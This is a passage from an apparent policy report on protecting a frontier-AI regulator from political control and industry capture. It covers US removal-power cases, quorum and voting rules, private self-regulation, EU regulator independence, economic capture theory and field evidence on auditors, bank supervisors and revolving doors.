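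An AI body would have trouble claiming the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for a precedent from the founding era, and it is hard to think of one for testing or licensing a technology. Congress could not safely avoid this problem by giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve, because a footnote in *Cook* declines to endorse new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Imitating the old banks would also risk regulatory capture. They were independent of presidents largely because private shareholders chose their directors, and the obvious shareholders in an AI body would be the developers.

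### The tools Congress still has

Congress can still decide how an agency works, even if it cannot protect the agency's leaders from being removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways to do this and warns that they could make an agency slow or unable to act.

**Senate confirmation** gives senators a say in who leads an agency, but not in how long that person stays. It can also be very slow. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) describes how the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide cases from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate delayed confirming nominees. An agency with a single head can usually carry on under an acting official, but most commissions cannot fill empty seats that way.

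**Quorum rules** set how many members must be present before a commission can act. They cause no delay while the seats are full, but they prevent the commission from acting once too many are empty. Bednar and Phillips count 15 commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. Congress would need to set the quorum in the statute, because commissions that write their own rules often choose lenient ones. After Trump removed all but one member of the credit union regulator's board, the agency declared that one person was a quorum.

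**Supermajority votes** force the president's party to win over someone from the other side, which slows agreement and sometimes prevents it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* describes a six-member agency whose statute requires four votes for most important decisions. Since neither party may hold more than three seats, a party-line vote leads to no action.

**Required procedures**, such as publishing a draft rule and answering comments on it, make an agency explain itself and give courts something to review, but they typically add months. The Commerce Department's licence requirement for Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which is shorter than an ordinary comment period. Congress could allow emergency orders that lapse unless the agency completes the full procedure, though officials would then have a reason to call many things emergencies.

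**Placement of powers** means dividing the work among agencies or moving it from one to another. If one agency tests a model and another decides on its release, a politician must influence both to control the process. But the agencies then need time to share information and settle disagreements, and every later change to the division needs a new law. The president's removal power also covers both agencies, so splitting federal powers protects better against a company than against a president. That power does not cover state bodies, and *Slaughter* does not prevent a state from protecting its own AI regulator from its governor.

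### A worked example

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission that can order a developer to delay or withdraw a model. Three members are from the president's party and two are from the other. Any three members make a quorum. Under majority voting, a motion passes if more than half of those present support it. Under the alternative rule, a motion needs four votes however many seats are filled. In the table, all members in office attend and vote with their party.

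| Members in office (president's party + other party) | Majority voting | Four votes required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | The president's party can pass or block anything | Each party can block the other |
| 3 + 1 | The president's party can pass or block anything | The one member of the other party can block anything |
| 3 + 0 | The president's party can still act | Nobody can act |
| 2 + 2 | Each party can block the other | Every member can block anything |

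With majority voting, the two minority members can argue and publish dissents but cannot stop a decision on their own. The president can fire them both, and the commission still has its quorum. With five members present, one member of the majority can defeat a motion by siding with the minority, but the president can fire that person too.

The four-vote rule makes firing commissioners less useful to a president. The three members from the president's party need at least one minority member's vote, so if the president removes both minority members, the commission cannot order anything. But a president who wants to protect a friendly developer may welcome that. Legis1 reported that in July 2026 the Election Assistance Commission, which needs three votes to act, lost three of its four members through dismissals and resignations and could no longer function.

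To stop an order, a developer needs three of the five members on its side under majority voting, but only two under the four-vote rule. The four-vote rule therefore makes capture easier if a model can go on sale unless the commission objects. If every release needs the commission's approval, the rule makes capture harder, because the developer must persuade four members instead of three.

Congress could try to prevent a standstill with a clause like the one in the Federal Reserve Act, which requires five votes for certain decisions but accepts a unanimous vote when fewer than five governors are in office. In the AI commission, however, a similar clause would reward the president for firing both minority members, because the remaining three could then act by unanimous vote. A temporary exception for urgent safety orders would do less damage.

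In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Todd Phillips, who co-wrote the quorum study, proposes instead that a commission should be able to act only when members of both parties are in office. Minority-party members would take part but have no veto. A president who fired them would halt the agency until the Senate confirmed replacements, so the rule works only if the president wants the agency to act. The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions* describes another suggestion from Bednar and Phillips, that courts could forbid a removal that breaks a quorum until a successor is ready, but this looks unlikely after *Slaughter*.

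### Giving the work to a private body

Congress could instead assign oversight to a self-regulatory organisation. This is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. The best-known American example is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers under the SEC.

Under the US Constitution, a private body may help to regulate its industry, but a public agency must have the final say. This rule goes back to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

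Calling a body private does not settle its legal status. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a non-profit corporation that Congress had set up to inspect auditors. The SEC appointed its board members and could remove them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. The Court held that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck out the board members' protection but left the board's powers in place, and the SEC dismissed the board's chairman in 2021. An AI standards board with government-appointed members would probably be treated the same way, even if Congress set it up as a private corporation.

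FINRA chooses its own leaders, so the dispute over it has mainly been about how closely the SEC must supervise it. In 2024 FINRA was using a fast procedure to try to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the expulsion. Alpine would probably have gone out of business by the time the SEC reviewed it. A federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred the expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. The court did not strike down FINRA as a whole, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

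Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the communications regulator made the final decisions. It also told lower courts to reconsider their conflicting rulings on a private horse racing authority. Judges had disagreed about whether FTC review was enough if it came only after the authority had punished someone.

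These cases suggest that a private organisation could draft AI safety standards, test models and recommend action. Its legal position would be much weaker if it could stop a release immediately and leave the developer to appeal afterwards. That is a drawback, because speed is one of the main reasons to use private oversight. The president could also fire the leaders of the agency supervising the organisation. He could not directly dismiss the organisation's own staff or cut its budget, so it would still have some independence from him, but that independence would come from letting someone other than the government choose its leaders. If developers choose them, the risk of capture rises.

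### Two models of independence in Europe

EU law has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, and for data protection it requires the independence that US law now mostly forbids. Every member state must have a data protection authority, which enforces privacy law against companies and public bodies. The General Data Protection Regulation requires these authorities to act with "complete independence". They may not take instructions from anyone, they choose their own staff, and they have separate public budgets. A government can dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

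The EU's Court of Justice has strictly enforced the independence of data protection authorities. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because regional governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies. The risk of political influence was enough, without proof that anyone had interfered. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early, even though Hungary did so as part of reorganising the office.

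The AI Office has no such status, because it is part of the European Commission. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that member states' institutions help enforce the wider AI Act. Those national authorities must act independently and impartially, but the Act does not give them all the guarantees that privacy regulators have.

The commissioners are barred from taking instructions from national governments, which gives the AI Office some protection from their ministers. It has much less protection from the Commission itself, which also wants to build up a European AI industry and negotiates with Washington over trade. A commissioner could go easy on an American developer for the sake of a trade agreement without breaking any rule like the one Hungary broke.

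The EU could legally create a separate AI agency, but only with limited discretion. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may not hand wide policy discretion to outside bodies. It applied the principle more flexibly in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority restrict short selling because the law defined that power precisely. The EU could probably give an AI agency narrow powers to test and restrict models if the law defined them with similar precision.

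The privacy regulators are independent of ministers but have still been criticised as too gentle with industry. Ireland's authority supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. When it examined Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, it proposed no fine. Its counterparts in other countries objected, and in 2023 the board on which they all sit required it to fine Meta, and the fine came to €1.2 billion.

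## Economic theory: why regulators are captured and what should prevent it

The law determines who can dismiss a regulator, but a regulator may have other people to please. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to predict who those people will be by assuming that officials, politicians and companies all respond to rewards.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

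Stigler listed four things a government can do for an industry: pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, and fix prices. Industries often prefer barriers against competitors over cash subsidies, because cash would attract new firms to share it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry.

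That $5 billion came to about $25 for each American, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. A single refiner, however, could gain millions. Elections don't correct this, because each vote covers hundreds of issues. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, and few voters will notice the refusals.

Frontier AI has a similar imbalance. A few developers have a lot at stake in any rule, while the people an AI accident might harm don't know that they are the ones at risk. A rule could also keep out competitors without mentioning them. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million on tests before a release. A company that spends $1 billion on training can easily afford this, but a start-up may have to give up.

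Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, rail journeys were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains), and roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker, with only nine of 22 estimates statistically significant, though all nine went in the direction he expected.

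He also recognised that an industry seldom gets everything it wants, because procedures cause delay, outsiders join the negotiations, and small firms have votes. When the government shared out the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received the equivalent of 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%.

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman models a regulator who sets a price to win as much political support as possible. Support from the industry rises with its profit, and support from buyers falls as the price rises. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases buyers. At the competitive price, a small increase gives producers a profit they did not have, and they may reward the regulator for it. The regulator therefore usually sets a price between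 the two.

The same reasoning implies that how much testing a regulator demands from AI developers will depend on how closely voters are watching. Some evidence from mining supports this. Gordon and Hafer, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that US mine safety regulators became more aggressive after widely reported disasters. An AI regulator might likewise be strict after a serious incident and relax as the public loses interest.

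### A legislature, an agency and a company

Stigler and Peltzman treated regulation rather like a purchase and said little about how an agency could favour a company without the legislature finding out. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) explains this by what each side knows. Its theory has three levels: a legislature, an agency and a company.

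1. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but the legislature does not. The legislature needs the company's product, so it offers terms that even a high-cost company could accept. A low-cost company can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference.
2. The agency investigates. It may find proof of the company's true costs, or it may learn nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it.
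3. The legislature announces how it will reward the agency for each possible report.
4. The company, which knows what the agency has found, can offer a favour in return for silence.
5. The agency either hands over its proof or claims to have found nothing, and the legislature pays accordingly.

Laffont and Tirole thought bribes to regulators were uncommon and put more weight on other favours, such as future jobs, friendships, and contributions to politicians who have influence over the agency. A company can also refrain from criticising the agency in public.

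For AI, replace the proof of low costs with a test result showing that a model is dangerous. The developer gains if the agency buries it. The legislature can prevent this if it satisfies a no-collusion condition:

(1 + λ)(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>) ≥ Φ

- s<sub>1</sub> is what the agency receives if it reports the evidence. In practice this could include its budget, its staff's careers and its reputation.
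- s<sub>0</sub> is what the agency receives if it reports nothing.
- Φ (the Greek letter phi) is what the developer gains if the evidence stays hidden.
- λ (lambda) measures how wasteful it is to pass a favour to the agency. A favour worth $1 to the agency costs the developer $(1 + λ).

By staying silent, the agency gives up s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>, so the developer must offer a favour worth at least that much. The favour costs the developer (1 + λ) times its value to the agency, so the deal isn't worth making if that cost is at least as much as the developer would gain from the agency's silence.

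Suppose a developer saves $60 million by hiding a dangerous result and so avoiding a delay and further training. Suppose also that λ is 1, so each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the developer two. The agency must then be at least $30 million better off for reporting the result than for hiding it. No government is likely to pay a team of testers that much for one finding, so it has to reduce what the developer saves by hiding the result, raise λ, or both.

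Another source of evidence would help, because if someone else reveals the result with probability q, the developer's average gain from the deal falls to (1 − q)Φ. Laffont and Tirole's original condition doesn't include q, but it is simple to add.

| Change | Developer's gain from hiding the result (Φ) | Waste in passing favours (λ) | Chance that someone else reveals it (q) | Smallest reward gap that prevents a deal |
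|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 million | 1 | 0 | $30 million |
| Smaller gain from concealment | $20 million | 1 | 0 | $10 million |
| Costlier favours | $60 million | 4 | 0 | $12 million |
| Another source of evidence | $60 million | 1 | 50% | $15 million |
| All three | $20 million | 4 | 50% | $2 million |

### What follows for the design of an overseer

Laffont and Tirole's main recommendation is to reduce the gain from concealment. In their model, the legislature does this by giving a high-cost company less incentive to cut its costs. This makes it less profitable for a low-cost company to pretend that its costs are high, but it also causes some inefficiency.

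The more severely the law treats a dangerous finding about an AI model, the more the developer gains by hiding it. The recommendation then requires a larger reward gap for the overseer. If a bad result means cancelling a model worth $1 billion, the gap in the example rises from $30 million to $500 million. A law that lets the developer fix the problem and try again gives it less reason to hide the result. Heavy penalties for concealment also make hiding less attractive. In the example with a 50% chance of discovery, a $60 million fine would remove the developer's average gain from hiding the result.

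An agency's silence benefits a developer only if the developer may then release its model without proof of safety. Laffont and Tirole found something similar. When they let the legislature do without a high-cost company altogether, a company no longer gained by pretending to have high costs. If release requires proof of safety, a developer would instead want the agency to accept weak evidence, but the theory rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence.

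Companies find it harder to do officials favours when the law bans gifts or makes officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Whistleblowers, outside researchers and public hearings can supply more evidence. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator that may side with the industry, and hearings at which watchdog groups can challenge a proposed rule. How much the hearings help depends on how effective the watchdogs are. An AI watchdog that cannot test the model itself may have little to contribute.

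Laffont and Tirole also found that the threat of capture can be costly even if no company ever buys a favour. In the main version of their theory, the legislature always rewards the regulator enough to prevent a deal, but the public still pays for those rewards and for the inefficient rules that reduce temptation. The absence of such deals would therefore not prove that the safeguards were unnecessary.

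Another of their results is that pressure from opposing groups does not necessarily cancel out. They give the example of a factory whose pollution rises with its output. The factory wants the legislature to remain ignorant of its costs so that it can make more profit. Local residents may want the same, because an ignorant legislature orders less production. Both groups then have a reason to keep the agency quiet. In AI, a safety campaigner who wants dangerous results published has no reason to buy an agency's silence, but a rival developer might gain if the agency hid evidence that a competitor's model was safe.

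The theory depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the legislature wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. In the United States, the president can also now fire an agency's leaders for reporting an unwelcome result, so Congress does not fully control the agency's rewards. The second assumption is that evidence is clear once found. But AI tests often give ambiguous results, and an agency that earns a bonus for each dangerous finding may interpret them too pessimistically.

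### Splitting the work between regulators

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that a government can make capture harder by dividing the work among several agencies, because each agency then knows only part of what the company has to hide. They found this even while assuming that each agency would take favours if it could.

Suppose, for example, that one agency tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks and another tests whether it can help make biological weapons. Hiding a bad cyber result saves the developer $60 million if the biological test was clean, but only $20 million if that test also found a danger, because the developer must then delay its release anyway. A single agency that ran both tests would know when it could demand a favour costing $60 million. A separate cyber agency doesn't know the biological result, and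 if it asks for too much, the developer may refuse and expose it. To avoid that risk, it can ask for a favour costing no more than $20 million. With λ at 1, the legislature can then prevent the deal with a reward gap of $10 million instead of $30 million.

This result holds only if each agency makes only offers that the company would accept whatever the other agency has found. An agency willing to risk refusal could still demand the larger favour.

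A government could also have two agencies run the same test, so the developer would have to silence both. The gap for each agency can then be $15 million, but if both are rewarded for reporting, the total is still $30 million, and the public also pays for a second set of tests. Both agencies would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that dividing power between two regulators reduced the company's gains from its private information and could help a government keep its commitments, but made production less efficient.

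Dividing the work has the opposite effect if companies can choose their regulator. Carpenter and Moss note that banks sometimes choose a legal form that puts them under the least demanding supervisor. Suppose an AI developer could choose and pay one of several testing bodies. A body that reported dangerous results would lose customers, so s<sub>1</sub> would be lower than s<sub>0</sub>. The left side of the no-collusion condition would then be negative, and the developer would not need to offer any favour. Experiments on auditors have tested this prediction directly. Splitting powers between agencies is therefore safest when every developer must deal with all of them.

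### Capture without a bargain

In Laffont and Tirole's theory, a captured agency knows the truth and conceals it. But an agency can also favour an industry because it knows too little. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, showed that in a complex industry even a regulator who wants only to serve the public may have to rely on the companies for information. The companies can use that reliance to get better treatment. Even so, the public may be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

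Rewards for honesty do little in this situation. If an AI agency's tests detect a dangerous ability only one time in ten, the agency will usually miss it, however honest it is. McCarty's analysis also counts against splitting the work among several small agencies, because each may understand less than one large agency would and depend more on the developers. He recommends training and career paths that let government experts advance without going to work for the industry. In the same volume, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the federal firearms bureau. He found the health agencies more independent of the industries they oversee, partly because they had built their own scientific expertise.

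Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. The official sincerely believes that what helps the industry also helps the public, so investigators have no favour or secret to uncover. An AI regulator whose friends and former colleagues all work at developers might come to regard a fast release as normal and a delay as needing justification.

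Kwak suggests hiring from a wider range of backgrounds, consulting academics, and assigning someone inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view. Consulting academics is only a partial remedy. The economist Luigi Zingales warns that industries can influence them too, and many AI researchers depend on developers for money, jobs or access to models.

Cultural capture is hard to tell from an honest judgement that the industry is right. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if companies set out to benefit themselves by shaping officials' thinking and the public lost as a result. This definition prevents people from calling every industry-friendly official captured, but it also excludes officials who absorb the industry's views simply by working alongside it, even though the public may suffer just as much.

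### Whether AI safety rules are especially prone to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture. He thinks this danger justifies a presumption against such rules, though good enough evidence could overturn it.

Economic theories of regulation suggest that AI regulators are at risk of capture. The AI industry has a few rich companies, officials depend on those companies for information, and testing costs burden small competitors most. Companies may also defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who thought this was why large textile firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust.

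Sincere public concern can make capture easier. Economists call this the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. On this view, a large developer could support strict licensing in the name of safety while hoping it will keep out smaller rivals.

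But none of this shows that a particular safety rule serves the industry. Stigler thought economists should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this and demand proof of intent, because almost any rule benefits someone, so an investigator who looks for a winner will almost always find one.

Judging capture only by who benefits can be misleading. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the influence of existing stations, which gained from having fewer competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper influence by the stations. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers. Similarly, a leading developer's support for a safety rule is a reason to examine the rule, but it doesn't prove capture.

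The public interest is also difficult to establish in AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the aims that a legislature has written into law as one possible measure. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so this measure helps little at the federal level. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and people who think it is an ordinary technology may disagree about whether a strict rule is a sensible precaution or a favor to large developers.

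Metcalf's presumption also requires judging how much harm capture would do. Moss and Carpenter compare three quantities: the benefits of a regulation (B), its ordinary costs (K), and the further loss from capture (C). In the simplest version, the regulation is worth having if B − K − C is above zero. Suppose a safety law prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion. Capture would have to lose the public more than $6 billion a year before it would be better off without the law. Evidence that a rule is easy to capture makes some loss more likely, but does not show that the loss would be that large.

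Metcalf could fairly reply that he is making a forecast, and that nobody can prove what companies intend to do to an agency that does not yet exist. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real capture. Their standard works well for judging an existing agency, especially when someone wants to abolish it. A legislature designing a new agency shouldn't wait for such proof, because the agency's powers may be hard to withdraw later. It can use Metcalf's warning to choose rules that are harder to exploit. California's SB 53, for example, spares smaller developers its heaviest duties.

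A presumption against regulation would also fail to account for capture that keeps rules weak. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Companies persuade officials to repeal rules, leave them unenforced, or write them more loosely than the public interest requires. They think that in recent decades American companies have more often tried to weaken regulation than to use it against competitors. If an industry succeeds in this, the government may never create an agency that could be captured.

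The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, makes a similar criticism of AI policy in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. It argues that most AI safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies such as Scale AI helped the British and American testing institutes set standards. This is evidence that companies had access to the testing institutes, but they may also have supplied expertise that the testing institutes lacked. To show corrosive capture, AI Now would need the same proof of intent and harm as Metcalf. Congress can fail to pass a law because of lobbying, but also because its members disagree or because most bills fail.

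The two kinds of capture should be distinguishable by companies' lobbying. Companies that want a barrier against competitors should support costly licensing and oppose exemptions for small firms. Companies that want weak oversight should ask for voluntary commitments, narrow definitions and limits on state laws. A large developer may do both, supporting a rule it already meets while resisting inspections of its internal models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues have looked for evidence of what AI companies do, as have Birhane, Angius and colleagues in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026).

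## Field experiments and natural experiments on auditors and regulators

Economic theory predicts that inspections will be lenient when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Ordinary records can't confirm this, because an inspector who reports that a factory is clean may be telling the truth or may want to be hired again. A good test needs a second measurement of the same factory and a comparison group of factories under different rules. Four economists obtained both in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

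### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered many of the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing the certificate. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

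In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

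The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
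3. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the technicians would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the technicians' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

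Near the end of the trial, the technicians also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the technicians' readings were over the limit. The auditors' readings were also concentrated just below the limit. The technicians' readings would have shown the same concentration if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, but they did not.

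| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors volunteering. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining gap in particle readings shows.

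The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

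The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where plants expected a severe penalty.

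The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay mattered, but no comparison group had the other three changes without it. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately after technicians had recently checked one of their plants, which suggests that the repeat checks had an effect of their own.

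Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not assigned at random. This reasoning is convincing, but the trial did not test it, so a government that adopted only central payment could not count on the same results.

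The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the technicians might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### One bank, two supervisors

Public inspectors can apply the same rules differently even though they don't compete for customers in this way. This is usually hard to prove, because an agency that looks lenient may simply supervise healthier companies. American state-chartered banks allow a fairer comparison because state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size and condition. The timing is fixed in advance, so a bank can't wait for the more lenient supervisor. Any lasting difference between the two sets of ratings therefore probably comes from the supervisors.

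*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses the rotation of banks between federal and state supervisors to compare the two groups' ratings from 1996 to 2010. Supervisors rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on factors such as capital, loans and management. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, and state supervisors reversed some of those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans when a federal supervisor was in charge.

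In the 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks whose state supervisors were more lenient, relative to federal ones, were more likely to end up in severe distress. This suggests that the state supervisors were missing or ignoring real problems, rather than that the federal supervisors were too strict. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the ratings themselves because it compares different banks, which may have differed in other ways.

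In the 2012 draft, the researchers wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013, they instead attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, which they defined to include officials treating banks leniently in the hope of a job.

State regulators disputed some of the data. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, they also objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, itself a federal bank supervisor. The conflict of interest was real, but it doesn't explain why state leniency was associated with later distress.

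A state official may avoid downgrading a bank simply to protect lending to local businesses. This is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition unless the banks worked to bring it about, but it can still expose depositors and taxpayers to a bank failure. A government that tests AI models while trying to build up its own AI industry has a similar conflict of aims, even if no developer lobbies the testers.

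### When a future job softens or sharpens enforcement

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that hopes of a job made state bank supervisors lenient, but researchers have reached different conclusions about other agencies. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues describe two ways an official might try to earn a job in industry. The official might do favours for possible employers, which would weaken enforcement. They call this rent seeking. Under what they call the human capital hypothesis, the official instead builds a reputation for skill by becoming an expert and winning difficult cases, which would strengthen enforcement.

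Patent examiners, who decide which inventions deserve a patent, seem to favour their future employers. Some examiners later join law firms that file patent applications for clients, and Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. According to Boult's *Granted Patents a Result of Revolving Door*, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms. The extra patents had broader claims than others, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality.

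Examiners were also lenient towards firms that were only potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, as one would expect if examiners were thinking about their next job, with or without an explicit deal. Firms might still have hired examiners because they had found them easy to work with, and Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* notes that the data cannot rule this out or show what the examiners intended.

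Lawyers at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, seem to behave differently. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 who had worked on civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been more aggressive. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early version of the study, they had been more likely to name a chief executive as a defendant or refer a case to the Justice Department.

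The sample omits investigations dropped before they reached court, and dropping an investigation is an important way to do a company a favour. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this problem in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C.* His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

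Both results could be right, because the jobs on offer are different. A law firm that files patents gains directly when an examiner grants one. A firm that defends companies against the SEC is usually not the defendant itself. It gets more work when the SEC is aggressive, and it has reason to hire a lawyer who has won difficult cases. An official might also be strict in general but lenient towards one possible employer, and a study of average strictness could miss this.

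Officials also move from industry into government. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that Cox and Thomas were concerned that the people who run the SEC's divisions may bring an industry outlook with them. The review stresses that the revolving door's effects vary from one agency to another.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector during booms. Agencies therefore lose staff when the industry is growing fastest. If regulators respond to job prospects as patent examiners do, those who stay also have the most reason to be lenient at those times.

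### Drug approvals before a deadline

Regulators can also make worse decisions when they are short of time. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of urgent ones within six.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it was withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. FDA staff then found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings. He said the FDA's own records had missed some as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives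 both sets of figures:

| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

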